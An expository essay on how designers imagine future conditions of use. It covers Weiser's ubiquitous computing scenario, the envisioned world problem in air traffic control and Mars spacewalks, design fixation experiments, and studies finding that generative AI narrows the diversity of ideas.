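# The Limits of Imagination in Designing for Future Technical Systems

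## Designing for conditions that do not yet exist

Engineers settle the layout of a control room or the format of a file before anyone has used it, so they cannot observe the conditions in which it will be used. This matters little for a familiar product such as a kettle, because next year's buyers will resemble this year's, but it matters much more for a new kind of technical system. People may use the system decades after it is designed, and the system will itself change the activity it serves, a difficulty that researchers who study human work call the envisioned world problem. Designers anticipate these conditions partly through measurement and partly through imagination. Some limits of imagination come from the way people think, and others may apply to any forecaster.

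### Sal's morning

Mark Weiser's *The Computer for the 21st Century*, published in *Scientific American* in 1991, is one of the best-known attempts to describe future conditions. It proposed ubiquitous computing, in which hundreds of small networked computers in every room would fit so well into daily life that people would stop noticing them. Weiser managed the computer science laboratory at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. His group had already built prototypes in three sizes, called tabs (about an inch across), pads (about a foot) and boards (about a yard). He thought a list of parts gave no sense of what living among these computers would be like, so he told the story of a woman named Sal.

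Sal's alarm clock notices that she is stirring and asks "Coffee?", though it understands only yes and no. Her windows display electronic traces of neighbours who have come and gone. At breakfast she circles a quotation in a paper newspaper with a pen that sends the passage to her office. She has lost the manual for her garage door opener, but a tab that the manufacturer fixed inside the manual's cover beeps until she finds it. A display in her car warns her of a traffic jam and later helps her park. At work she shares a "virtual office" with a colleague, Joe, whose document appears on her wall when she gestures with a tab. She tracks down Mary, a woman she half remembers, by searching the past two weeks for meetings with more than six people new to her.

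Much of this has become ordinary. Drivers watch live traffic, colleagues in different cities mark up one document while they talk, and people attach beeping tags to things they tend to lose. Weiser also foresaw some of the harms, warning that computers able to sense everyone near them could be as useful to overzealous officials and marketing firms as they were to Sal.

Reeves, Goulden and Dingwall (2016) point out in *The Future as a Design Problem* that the life around the devices is still that of suburban California in the late 1980s. Sal gets her children off to school, drives to work, has her own office and keeps office hours, although earlier writers on the future had expected technology to free people from the nine-to-five day.

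Reeves and colleagues attribute this to the need to recruit people who will build the vision, rather than to a failure of imagination. Readers who recognise nothing in a vision will not follow it, and the familiar parts help them find their way. On this account, Weiser may have kept California unchanged on purpose, or simply because a magazine story needed a setting; the text alone does not show which. Either way, engineers who worked from the story inherited its social world along with its machines.

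Weiser also misjudged how attached people would become to their own devices. He thought the idea of a "personal" computer was misplaced, that laptops were a transitional step, and that a pad that people had to carry from place to place was a failure. In his scenario, Sal uses whatever tab lies on the desk. Twenty years later, Schmidt, Pfleging, Alt and colleagues (2012), in *Interacting with 21st-Century Computers*, found that the mobile phone had become the main computing platform worldwide, and that people carried it everywhere, filled it with intimate photographs and messages, and treated it as a status symbol.

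### Forecast, projection, scenario, speculation

Sal's morning is a characterised future, meaning a description of future conditions definite enough to design for, whether or not it comes true. Weiser imagined hundreds of machines in a room, coming and going at any time. He could conclude that the wireless networks of 1991 had too few channels, and that operating systems such as DOS and Unix would have to stop assuming that a computer's configuration stays fixed while it runs. Those conclusions were useful to his laboratory in 1991 regardless of how people would live in 2011. The prediction "computers will be everywhere" would not qualify as a characterised future, because it gives designers no indication of what to build.

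A description of a future can rest on several kinds of statement, which differ most clearly in what would count as failure. Weiser's article contains nearly all of these kinds.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it fails if the event does not occur. Weiser made one when he wrote that ubiquitous computing would become the dominant way of using computers over the next 20 years. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, an essay on the same programme, predicted that it would overtake personal computing around 2005–2020. Both forecasts give dates, but neither defines what would count as ubiquitous computing. Schmidt and colleagues show that whether Weiser was right depends on the definition. Phones are highly visible objects, which counts against him. Yet when they asked people about their phones, many did not know the model and few knew anything about the processor; they talked about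 what they did with the phone. In that sense the computer had vanished, as Weiser said it would. A good forecast also gives a probability, in which case a single miss does not refute it. Events given a 70 percent chance should fail to happen about three times in ten, so judging such forecasts requires many of them.

A projection extends a measured trend into the future. Weiser reported that processors had reached a million instructions per second in 1986 and were doubling in speed each year. Ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024, so the trend alone gives about a billion instructions per second in 1996. Some industry observers expected growth to level off about 1994, after eight doublings, at 256 million. Weiser's own figure was a billion by about the end of the decade, which allows six years for the last two doublings. A projection is wrong if its measurements or arithmetic are wrong. If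 the trend later changes, the calculation is still correct, and the error lies in the added forecast that the trend would continue.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Its makers normally use it as part of a set and do not offer it as a prediction. Weiser's story about Sal can therefore still work as a scenario even though its world never arrived. A scenario would fail if its parts could not exist together, or if every scenario in the set relied on the same assumption and that assumption proved false. The story is weaker on the second test because Weiser did not write others, such as one in which offices had emptied or people refused to let a network track their location.

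Speculation is even less constrained. It presents an imagined state of affairs to provoke thought, and that state may be improbable or unwelcome. It fails if it changes nobody's thinking. Weiser introduced Sal in a similar spirit. He wrote that extrapolating from his prototypes was like trying to predict James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake* just after the invention of the clay tablet.

Readers did not keep forecast and story apart. In *Envisioning Ubiquitous Computing* (2012), Reeves traces how researchers took up the story of Sal as if it were a forecast. One widely cited research agenda of 2001 used its own fictional scenes to set out the problems the field should solve, and said the scenes looked feasible within a few years. The confusion matters because people hold forecasters, unlike storytellers, to account when the future they describe does not arrive. In *Building the Future with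 Envisioning* (2013), Reeves suggests treating Sal as a useful fiction and asking what it did for the people who used it. At PARC, it gave scattered projects a shared vocabulary and direction, and it drew in recruits. This is a fair way to read Sal, but not the whole article, since Weiser attached a twenty-year term to his central claim. It should not become a general excuse either, because anyone whose forecast has failed could say afterwards that it was only a story.

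### Pragmatic projection and grand vision

Reeves and colleagues distinguish two ways that institutions bring the future into design. In pragmatic projection, which tends to determine what designers could build, practitioners collect ever more detailed knowledge of the past to predict the future. When a prediction fails, they blame small data sets or weak computers. In grand vision, which tends to determine what designers should build, people announce the world they want and ask others to act now in ways that will seem right once that world exists, so that the announcement helps to bring it about.

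Ubiquitous computing used both a vision, Sal, and a projection, Moore's law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, and it made the necessary hardware seem certain to arrive. But as Reeves notes, chip manufacturers adopt it as a production target, so it holds partly because they work to meet it. Reeves and colleagues add that software tends to grow until it uses up the new capacity. A designer who considers only the transistor count may therefore miss other possible futures.

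Their deeper objection to grand vision comes from Alfred Schütz, a sociologist and philosopher who wrote about knowledge of future events in 1959. Schütz argued that people anticipate the future using "typifications", general templates drawn from their own past and from what others have told them. A commuter expects a train that is rather full and a few minutes late, but the template doesn't specify the passengers or the exact delay. Only the event itself can supply those details, so Schütz concluded that whatever people expect "will never occur as it has been expected". The train does still come, and forecasts about types of event can be perfectly accurate.

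The detail of what people do does not matter for many purposes, but it is most of the problem in designing a device that must respond to them from moment to moment. Reeves and colleagues borrow the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's phrase "normal natural troubles" for the small hitches that people run into and sort out all day without remarking on them. No vision of the future contains these troubles, because they arise only as people go about their activities.

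Context-aware computing, in which systems use sensors to work out a user's situation and adapt to it, shows the consequences of this. Sal uses such systems in Weiser's scenario. When she gestures with a tab, Joe's document goes to the wall, as she wanted. Reeves and colleagues ask how the tab could detect what she wanted. Weiser thought a computer that could detect merely which room it was in could adapt "without requiring even a hint of artificial intelligence". He described an automatic diary that assumes several people in one room are having a meeting, and that the subject is probably whatever files are on the display. This rule would record a farewell party as a meeting about any spreadsheet left open on the display.

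Engineers who set out to build Sal's world wrote more elaborate definitions of context and added more sensors, expecting Moore's law to make both cheaper. Reeves and colleagues judged in 2016 that decades of this work had largely failed. They cite an earlier diagnosis by the researcher Louise Barkhuus that a sensor's representation of a situation differs from the situation as people understand it. Schmidt and colleagues had found in 2012 that many smart-home prototypes worked in the laboratory but never left it, and that systems able to anticipate what users want were still extremely difficult to make. These judgments are at least ten years old and apply to the more ambitious forms of context awareness. Simple location detection was already an everyday feature of smartphones by 2012.

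Context awareness became a research field with its own problems and justifications, and researchers lost sight of the question of how computers might fit into everyday life, which the field was meant to help answer. Some of the field's problems were also left over from the story of Sal. Her machines prepare to log her in as she enters the building and finish when she reaches her office, which works only for people who have offices.

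### Known odds, unknown odds and possibilities nobody has listed

The future can be uncertain in different ways, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which the odds can be measured, by calculation or from records of many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. For example, suppose an urn holds red and black balls. Someone who knows that there are three red balls to every black one can put the chance of drawing red at 75 percent, while someone who knows only that both colours are there has to treat the chances as equal if forced to bet.

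When designers cannot calculate the odds of future conditions, the usual reason is that the case is close to unique. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who has no table of sufficiently similar decisions to show the chance of a mistake. He acknowledged that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that people in the manufacturer's position still form an estimate and a sense of how far to trust it. Designers are in much the same position. The maker of the first product of its kind has no existing customers to count, whereas the maker of an established product can rely on large numbers because, as Knight observed, an outsider can predict the wants of many people more accurately than one person can predict their own.

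Both people at the urn know what might come out of it. In a third condition, which economists and logicians now call unawareness, someone draws an object they had not thought could be in the urn. Knight mentioned this only in passing, when he added to his list of factors "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. People who have thought of a possibility can always put a rough number on it, however poor, and plan accordingly, even if they don't know the odds. If they have not thought of it, they can set aside ten percent for "something else", but they cannot write a specification for it.

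Strictly speaking, the limits of imagination concern this third condition. Better data can improve probability estimates for possibilities already listed, but adding new possibilities takes imagination.

Not all of Weiser's misses came from unawareness. He had considered the portable personal computer and judged it a passing phase, so with the phone he misjudged the odds. Other people had considered a change in working hours since at least the 1960s, and he either thought it unlikely or left it aside. The World Wide Web is a better candidate. Reeves presents it as the typical development that no vision of computing contained. But when Weiser's article appeared, Tim Berners-Lee was already building it at the physics laboratory CERN, in Geneva, to keep track of people, computers and projects there. Whether people are unaware of a development therefore depends on who they are and when they are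 considering the future. Berners-Lee had thought of the Web when nobody at PARC had, though only as an office tool and with no idea what it would become.

Considering one possibility can also keep designers from seeing others. Weiser had networked portable machines in 1991, but his article never mentions that their owners might one day choose them the way they choose clothes.

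## How new technology changes the work it was designed for

Even if designers could list every possibility, they would still have to allow for the effect of their own product. When a hospital replaces its doctors' paper notes with electronic records, for example, the new system changes how long a note takes, who reads it and where the doctor looks while the patient is talking. The system therefore ends the way of taking notes that its designers studied.

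The best-known form of this difficulty is the envisioned world problem, which David Woods and Sidney Dekker (2000) described in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. Designers of tools for places such as cockpits and control rooms usually begin by observing people who already do the job. Woods and Dekker asked how these observations can guide a design when the new tools will change the work itself, the skills that count as expertise and the ways things go wrong. Specialists in human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and work to people, had relied on breaking existing jobs into steps, on guidelines and on tests of nearly finished systems. Woods and Dekker thought that faster technical change had made these methods too simplistic, and that the discipline needed ways to collect evidence about how people perform with systems nobody has built yet.

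### Four properties of an envisioned world

In that article and a 2002 article with their colleague Mooij, Woods and Dekker attributed four properties to descriptions of future work. The air traffic control proposals they were studying illustrate each one. In the mid-1990s the American aviation industry was promoting "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own course, altitude and speed and use electronic alert zones to keep clear of other aircraft. Controllers, who until then had directed every aircraft in their area, would become traffic managers and step in only when something went wrong, a role engineers call management by exception.

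Plurality means that the same change could work out in several ways. Free flight might have left a few controllers calmly monitoring their screens, or it might just as easily have left them idle for hours and overwhelmed for minutes. Nobody could have known which from the proposal alone.

Any description of a future workplace is also underspecified, because it omits most of what working there would involve. For example, air traffic controllers were to take over when traffic became too dense for flexible routes or when safety required it. But density was still a hypothetical measure that combined the number of aircraft with the pattern of their movements, and the safety instruction was too vague for controllers to act on.

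A vision lacks grounding when it ignores or contradicts existing research. Advocates of free flight expected supervision to reduce air traffic controllers' workload. But a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steel plants had described supervisors who could see little of what their new automatic systems were doing. They often let faults grow because they were unsure how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections.

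Overconfidence is the belief that a new system will have the predicted effects and no others. SESAR, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic control, aimed to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer, halve costs and cut environmental impact by 10 percent by 2020. In the presentation *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023), a safety researcher who has long worked with Woods, asks whether anyone could reach all four targets at once.

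Hollnagel restates two of the properties as scales, groundedness and calibration. This is useful because designers can improve on both by consulting research and checking how earlier predictions turned out. Plurality and underspecification are harder to reduce, since even a careful, well-informed description of future work is incomplete and fits more than one outcome.

### Six practitioners and an aircraft without a radio

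Dekker and Woods had already tried to collect evidence about free flight in a series of studies within a NASA-funded project. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) reports one of them in detail. Waiting until the system existed would have given more realistic results, but by then hardly anyone could have changed it. So they invented "future incidents", which placed troubles that can occur under any technology (a failed radio, sudden turbulence, a cabin losing pressure) inside the proposed system. Because nobody had seen that system, they could not check how closely a mock-up resembled it. They instead based the validity of the studies on whether the problems were ones the future system would face and whether the people solving them had real expertise.

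The participants were four working air traffic controllers with almost 14 years' experience on average, an airline dispatcher with 10 years and a pilot with 32. They came to the laboratory over several days and learned the rules of free flight from fake pages of future handbooks. Then they gathered around a static picture of a future radar display. The researchers explained the traffic situation as one controller would to another at a change of shift, introduced a fault, and asked the group to deal with it under the new rules. The researchers set no hard time limit because they wanted the group to consider as many developments as possible.

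In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude-reporting equipment had also failed, just after the crew announced a climb. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one controller said it could be at 37,000 by then. The group also couldn't agree on where it would go. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, another expected it to fly to its destination and circle until its scheduled arrival, and the pilot doubted that most crews would do that. Someone suggested asking the airline's dispatcher, who might be able to tell from engine data whether the aircraft was climbing, but others objected to the amount of coordination this would take.

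The controllers also had to decide what to do about the incoming rush-hour traffic, which nobody on the ground was directing under free flight. One proposed taking charge of all the aircraft at once and keeping them five miles apart. Another said this would be "a mad scramble". The proposed rules allowed for pilots to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a controller busy with an emergency could not listen to them all. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft would mix directed and undirected traffic, which might make matters worse. A general warning would be of little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

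The group did not agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over or how much authority to take from the pilots. Dekker and Woods concluded that the three decisions constrain one another. A controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft are affected and has to take over many of them, which slows traffic and irritates pilots who see no reason for it. A controller who waits can see which aircraft matter, but by then the trouble is worse and there is time to instruct only a few. An alarm does not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to set its threshold, and it usually goes off too early or too late. Experience may not teach controllers much either, because if they step in early and nothing happens, they cannot tell whether anything would have happened without them.

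This was a small exercise, and its designers chose the incidents to find ways the system could break down, so it cannot show how often such trouble would occur. Dekker and Woods argue that training would help only marginally, but they could not test this because nobody had spent years working under free flight. Still, the proposal had made the controller's new job sound easy, and six people with a radar picture found a conflict in it before anyone had built the system. They also proposed remedies. In one of the studies, controllers suggested that telling aircraft in general where not to fly would be easier than telling each one where to go.

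Air traffic controllers still worry about becoming supervisors of automation. Svensson, Forsell and Lundberg (2021), in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, found that controllers expected more automation to make flying safer if it worked as intended, but feared losing their skills and their awareness of the traffic if their job became monitoring the automation and taking over when it failed. These are the expectations of people who know the work, not observed effects.

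### Why improvements get used up

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, described a general pattern behind such cases. New equipment lets people do more, so their managers ask more of them. Where the equipment fits the work badly, staff invent workarounds because they still have to get the job done. These usually succeed, so designers do not see the bad fit. When a workaround fails, investigators tend to blame human error.

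Woods quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that commanders had taken equipment meant to reduce fatigue and used it to demand more from its operators. He calls this the law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations use up any improvement by working faster or more intensively. He also rejects the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over a person's part in a job and leave the rest unchanged. A designer's promise about a new tool is therefore a hypothesis about how people will adapt to it, and Woods finds that such hypotheses are often quite wrong.

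The law that "every" system is stretched is based on many field observations in different industries, which makes the pattern credible. But observations gathered where technology had caused trouble cannot support a claim about every system. Designers would do better to treat the law as a warning to ask who will benefit from the time a new tool saves.

### Technology first or work first

The four properties are warnings about designers' visions and don't include a procedure for acting on them. Miller and Feigh (2019) tried to supply one in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*. They picture the problem as a graph, with the work (the people, the organisation and the demands of the job) on the horizontal axis and technical capability on the vertical axis. The present is at the lower left and the desired future at the upper right.

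Designers who put technology first try to move straight up the graph by building the new tool for today's work, and then to move across as the work catches up. Miller and Feigh argue that moving straight up is impossible because installing a tool immediately changes the work, often in ways nobody wanted. The path therefore bends, and the staff end up at a different point from the one designers planned. The distance between the two points represents the extra effort people must make to compensate. Miller and Feigh's main example is electronic medical records, which have lengthened data entry and interfered with conversations between doctors and patients. They also mention air traffic controllers who rejected an electronic version of the paper strips they use to track flights.

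Miller and Feigh's most expensive example is an American programme to automate air traffic control, which cost $5 billion over 14 years and never delivered a working system. They say it failed because it concentrated on technology and did not define the future work. They may be right, but a software project of this size can fail for many reasons, and they offer no evidence for this explanation over the others.

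Designers who put the work first describe the future work and imagine people doing it with today's tools. Some of those tools will still work, and others will obviously fail. The designers propose new tools only after this step, so that they have a known deficiency to correct and fewer solutions to consider.

This is sensible advice, but it shares a problem that Miller and Feigh find in the other route. If a new tool always changes the work, it does so whether designers install it first or last. They partly allow for this by drawing the final step as a range of directions and treating each new tool as a hypothesis to test. They do not compare the two routes on the same project, so their evidence for the second route consists of cases in which researchers have used it, including their own.

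### Spacewalks on Mars

Miller and Feigh's own case is a computer aid for astronauts on spacewalks far from Earth. Spacewalking astronauts depend heavily on specialists on the ground. According to a count Miller and Feigh cite, 28 percent of all spacewalks up to July 2016 ran into significant trouble that required the specialists' immediate help.

On Mars, help from Earth would come too late. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 20 minutes to travel between the two planets, depending on their positions, so an astronaut who reported a fault would wait 8 to 40 minutes for an answer even if someone on Earth replied instantly. Designers can know this delay in advance because it follows from the speed of light and the orbits of the planets, and it will apply to any crew, whatever equipment they carry.

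To work out what the delay would disrupt, Miller and Feigh needed a description of current spacewalks that did not depend on current equipment. They used cognitive work analysis, a method that Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) explains that the method identifies the constraints that shape mental work. One such constraint is the need to get back inside before the oxygen runs out, which would remain even if paper checklists, and the step of turning their pages, disappeared.

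The analysis starts with an abstraction hierarchy, a layered description of the work with its purposes at the top and the physical equipment at the bottom. Each layer shows why the layer below it is there and how people achieve the layer above it. Miller and Feigh concentrated on the top three layers, which cover the purposes of the work, the principles that govern it and the general functions that somebody must perform. They hold that these layers stay the same when the equipment changes.

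Miller and Feigh interviewed flight controllers and managers, and studied recordings from the International Space Station, the Space Shuttle and Apollo. Building the models took most of two years. Many people involved in spaceflight knew the astronauts' tools well but did not realise how much the ground staff contributed. Miller and Feigh then charted which functions matter in each phase of a spacewalk. Keeping to the timeline and managing life support stood out because controllers attend to them throughout.

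They wrote two kinds of requirement from the models. A cognitive work requirement names a decision that someone needs support to make, and an information relationship requirement specifies the context that makes a piece of data useful for that decision. Suppose an astronaut must judge whether to start another task. Knowing how much oxygen remains helps only if the display also shows the time needed for the task and the walk back. Flight controllers on the ground track this during spacewalks today, but on Mars the crew or their equipment must do it. The requirement is the same whether the crew or the equipment does the tracking.

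The requirements guided the design of a prototype, which Miller and Feigh tried in staged versions of future spacewalks and then in more tightly controlled laboratory tests. Trials like these can include known constraints, such as the signal delay, that trials under present conditions would leave out. But no crew has yet worked on Mars, so nobody can compare the staged spacewalks with real ones there.

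### Which constraints persist

The procedure depends on Miller and Feigh's claim that the constraints on present work will "more often than not" hold in the future. They do not count cases, and the result of a count would depend on how they described the constraints. A more abstract description will stay true for longer but give a designer less guidance. "Astronauts must manage life support" is true of every spacewalk, but it is of little use to a designer. "A controller in Houston watches the suit's readings and calls the astronaut" is specific enough to design for, but it does not hold on Mars.

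Physical and biological constraints are the safest to assume will still hold in a future system. Dekker and Woods relied on them too, since radios can fail and storms can form in air traffic systems of any period. The envisioned world problem must therefore allow for some things staying the same. In their study, aircraft still had to keep apart, but free flight would have changed who knew an aircraft's intentions and who had the authority to direct it, and these constraints caused the trouble.

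Constraints can also change at the top of the hierarchy, where Miller and Feigh expect the most stability. In *Envisaging the Future Air Traffic Management System*, Neal, Flach and colleagues (2011) used an abstraction hierarchy to examine the next 15 years of air traffic control, including changes in the system's purposes and priorities. Miller and Feigh say that an analyst should check whether the purposes of the work will persist. But a study of present work cannot show this, because governments, customers and managers decide what an organisation is for.

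A constraint sometimes causes trouble by persisting when the work changes. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls a discussion of flexible routes in which it became clear that controllers would not be able to detect every conflict between aircraft and would have to rely on automation. Charlie Billings, another participant, objected that controllers would still be held responsible, and that nobody can fairly answer for something over which they lack full authority. The rule about responsibility would have stayed the same, but controllers could no longer have lived up to it.

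Much of this is compatible with the view that tools redefine tasks. A persistent constraint sets a limit, and the law of stretched systems predicts that people will use a better tool to work closer to it. If a computer aid made spacewalks on Mars easier to manage, mission planners could schedule longer ones. The oxygen supply would still be finite, and the astronauts might have no more margin than before. A designer who had modelled only the constraints would identify the limits correctly but misjudge the workload.

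The researchers disagree more sharply about method. Woods and his colleagues describe work as having three elements: the people and machines that act, the tools and displays they use, and the demands of the outside world. Sanderson stresses that analysts cannot study these separately and then add up the results. Miller and Feigh do separate them when they imagine people doing future work with today's tools. This intermediate stage is best understood as a deliberate fiction. NASA would hardly send a crew to Mars with only today's equipment, but imagining such a mission lets designers see where that equipment would fail. For the finished system, designers still need something like Dekker and Woods's incidents, in which experienced people try to do the new work with the new tools. Some designers also leave users room to adapt a system later.

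These methods all depend on a field of practice, with trained staff to interview and a purpose likely to outlast the equipment. Analysts have extended them to other such settings. *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service*, for example, applies the first phase of cognitive work analysis to remote care in surgery. Consumer products often lack such a field. An analyst studying telephone use in 1991 would have found constraints that still hold, such as the need for a connection, but could not have interviewed anyone about storing intimate photographs or displaying the phone as a status symbol, because those uses did not yet exist.

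## Why imagined things resemble known ones and omissions go unnoticed

Designers who have no users to interview must imagine the users, the setting and the product. When psychologists gave people small invention tasks and compared the results with existing things, they found that people built new things out of familiar ones, often while trying not to. In experiments with lists of possible faults, people barely noticed when a list left out something important, even something they knew about.

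### Animals for another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to draw animals that might live on a distant planet. Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999), in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, report that the drawings uniformly had the main features of animals on Earth. The creatures had matching left and right sides, limbs for moving and handling things, and sense organs such as eyes. In one experiment Ward asked for creatures beyond the participants' "wildest imagination", and the same features appeared. He found the same tendency in science fiction writers, who have far more practice at inventing creatures. Ward called it structured imagination, meaning that newly imagined things tend to keep the typical properties of known members of their category.

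Some of this resemblance is defensible. A symmetrical body and legs are useful for walking on any planet, and a participant who drew a shapeless cloud might not have drawn an animal at all. But people do much the same with other categories. When asked to design new coins, they produced coins very similar to familiar ones, and when asked to name new detergents or pastas, they kept the usual number of syllables and endings.

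Ward's explanation, which he called the path of least resistance, is that inventing something is hard work, so people simplify it. Someone who has to imagine a new animal starts from a particular known one, usually the first that comes to mind, rather than from a general idea of what an animal is. They then carry over its properties with some changes. If this is right, people should most often start from the animals that come to mind most easily.

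Ward and his colleagues tested this in 2002. They asked 30 students to write down the first 20 animals they thought of. The students listed 147 different animals, and 28 of them listed a cat. Another 71 students drew a creature from a planet very different from Earth and, after handing in the drawing, wrote down what had influenced it. Of these, 45 named at least one particular animal from Earth. Only three of the 32 animals they named (goldfish, pterodactyl and slug) were missing from the first group's lists. The more students in the first group had listed an animal, the more often students in the second group named it as an influence.

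The same pattern held for tools and fruit. It persisted when the task conditions discouraged using the most common examples, and when the researchers urged people to be as creative as possible. How easily an example came to mind predicted its use better than people's ratings of how typical or familiar it was.

The students gave these reports afterward and may have misremembered where their ideas came from. An earlier experiment by Ward gives such reports some support, since people who said they had relied on birds when imagining feathered creatures also drew more birdlike animals. The correlations were moderate, though, and about a third of the students mentioned no Earth animal, so people often follow the path of least resistance, but not always. The commute and office that Weiser gave Sal are consistent with this process, but he may have kept those details on purpose.

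### Copying the example

Designers often begin a project by collecting pictures of existing products, whereas the people in Ward's experiments found their own starting point. David Jansson and Steven Smith showed in 1991 that seeing an example can affect a design. They asked senior engineering students, and in one experiment professional engineers, to design things such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some participants also received a drawing of a possible solution. According to *Design fixation*, a later paper on the mechanism, the researchers gave out the drawing under the pretext of showing the format they wanted.

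Both groups produced about as many designs, but the designs from people who had seen the drawing were more like it. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, add that people who saw an example also produced less flexible and less original work, and that designers in such experiments copy features even when those features do not suit the task. Jansson and Smith named this design fixation. Researchers now usually use the term for unintended copying of features, and measure it by counting how many of the example's features reappear.

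*Exposure effects in design idea generation* raises the possibility that designs share features with an example because of sampling probability, not unconscious conformity. Some features of a good example are among the likeliest for anyone to think of, and would have appeared without it. A control group that doesn't see the example deals with much of this objection, since it shows how often those features appear unprompted. Fixation is then measured as the increase over that rate among people who saw the example.

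Marsh and colleagues answered the objection more thoroughly by using features that people would not think of on their own. They told students that a computer program was inventing replacements for ordinary words, and showed them six of its words for members of a category. The words followed hidden rules. Those for fruit, for instance, all had three letters and ended in D. The students then had to invent words for two more members of the category without copying any aspect of the examples, but their words still tended to follow the rules. In a further experiment, the students could list the features they had been told to avoid, so they had not simply failed to notice them.

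A rule about the last letter of a made-up word has no practical merit, so the students had no good reason to keep it. They knew enough to obey the instruction but did not apply that knowledge while inventing. An earlier experiment by Marsh, Landau and Jason Hicks had a similar result. Groups of students suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents, and a week later each student had to offer four new ideas on each topic. About 20 percent of these "new" ideas came from the first session. Yet when the same students saw the old ideas mixed with fresh ones and had to say where each came from, they mistook old ideas for new ones at most a few percent of the time.

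Warning a design team not to copy last year's model is unlikely to be enough by itself. Checking a finished sketch against the old product should work better, because people recognise borrowed features more reliably than they avoid them.

### Generative AI and the variety of ideas

An image generator can produce hundreds of pictures that no designer has seen before, which might help designers avoid fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested this with 60 people with some visual design experience, most of them in their twenties. Each had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot, after seeing an example with 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could search Google Images and a third could use Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

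In their statistical model, a typical sketch by an unaided participant shared about three of the 14 features with the example, compared with between four and five for someone using either tool. The evidence that both tools increased fixation is strong. The difference between Midjourney and the image search is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the experiment gives little reason to think that AI causes more fixation than ordinary searching. Participants with Midjourney also produced fewer and less varied sketches, but the evidence for this is weaker, with an estimated 76 percent chance of a real reduction in number and 86 percent in variety.

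The interviews and screen recordings suggest why the tool did not help. Some people wrote prompts that described the example and got back more pictures like it. Others left the example behind but became attached to whatever the program drew, which the researchers call fixation displacement. Other experiments have given contradictory results, as *Inkspire* (2025) notes in presenting its own sketching tool. Polished pictures seem to fixate designers more than rough ones, so that tool can show AI images in a coarser form.

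Another worry is that many people who consult the same AI system will end up with the same ideas. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. Judges rated the ideas of people who worked with AI about a quarter of a standard deviation more creative than those of people who worked without it. The AI-assisted ideas were also much less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations, though this figure is based on only six comparisons.

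*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from students with ideas from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In 2021, before chatbots were common, 50 business students proposed products priced at $50 or less for college students. The researchers took 200 of these ideas, generated 200 more with GPT-4, and asked college-age Americans how likely they were to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas averaged 46 to 49 percent on a scale of purchase intent, against 40 percent for the students' ideas, and made up 35 of the best 40. The ratings barely changed when an AI model rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, so better writing does not explain the difference.

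The AI's ideas were much more alike than the students'. The researchers measured this with software that places each description in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then calculated the average distance between pairs. The students' ideas scored 0.773 for diversity, and GPT-4's scored 0.585 with a plain prompt. Newer models mostly scored higher than GPT-4, but none of the 11 or so versions tested reached the students' score. o3-mini proposed a disproportionate number of desk organisers.

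How much this matters depends on what the ideas are for. A company that wants one product to sell next year might reasonably prefer GPT-4's list. A designer who does not know the conditions of use needs ideas that suit different conditions, and several good ideas about the same need cover few of them. The student ideas furthest from anything the AI suggested had lower purchase-intent ratings, and some may be bad ideas. But those ratings measure what customers want now, so they are poor evidence about uses that customers have not met yet.

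Sun (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, argues that generative AI models themselves suffer from design fixation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) compares a model's training data to the set of examples in a fixation experiment, except that everyone who uses the model has in effect seen the same set. Terwiesch and colleagues found support for this. When they asked for one idea at a time, each in a fresh session, diversity fell to 0.452, the lowest score in the comparison. Each session may have started from the same likely idea, while a session that has to produce a long list must eventually move on to others. Telling the model to make its ideas bolder, and then bolder again, also reduced diversity, and many of the resulting ideas included a scent.

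Changing what the model started from worked much better. Giving it a different random persona in each session, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, brought diversity to 0.757. Arbitrary constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope, gave 0.735, and problems students had identified gave 0.739. Mixing the output of four companies' models gave 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score.

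These remedies may not work in other settings. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed ideas from an earlier contest on reusing and recycling materials, and there random personas made the AI's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. The personas that worked were mostly potential buyers of the product, which could explain the difference. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a set of metaphors from simulated people was less varied than every set from real people, and making the model's output more random increased variety but made the text less fluent. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts designed to break fixation made single ideas more novel, but models from different companies still proposed similar solutions, most of them digital. That is less encouraging for mixing models, although *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial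 Hivemind?* (2026) has since reopened the question of how well the evidence supports such convergence.

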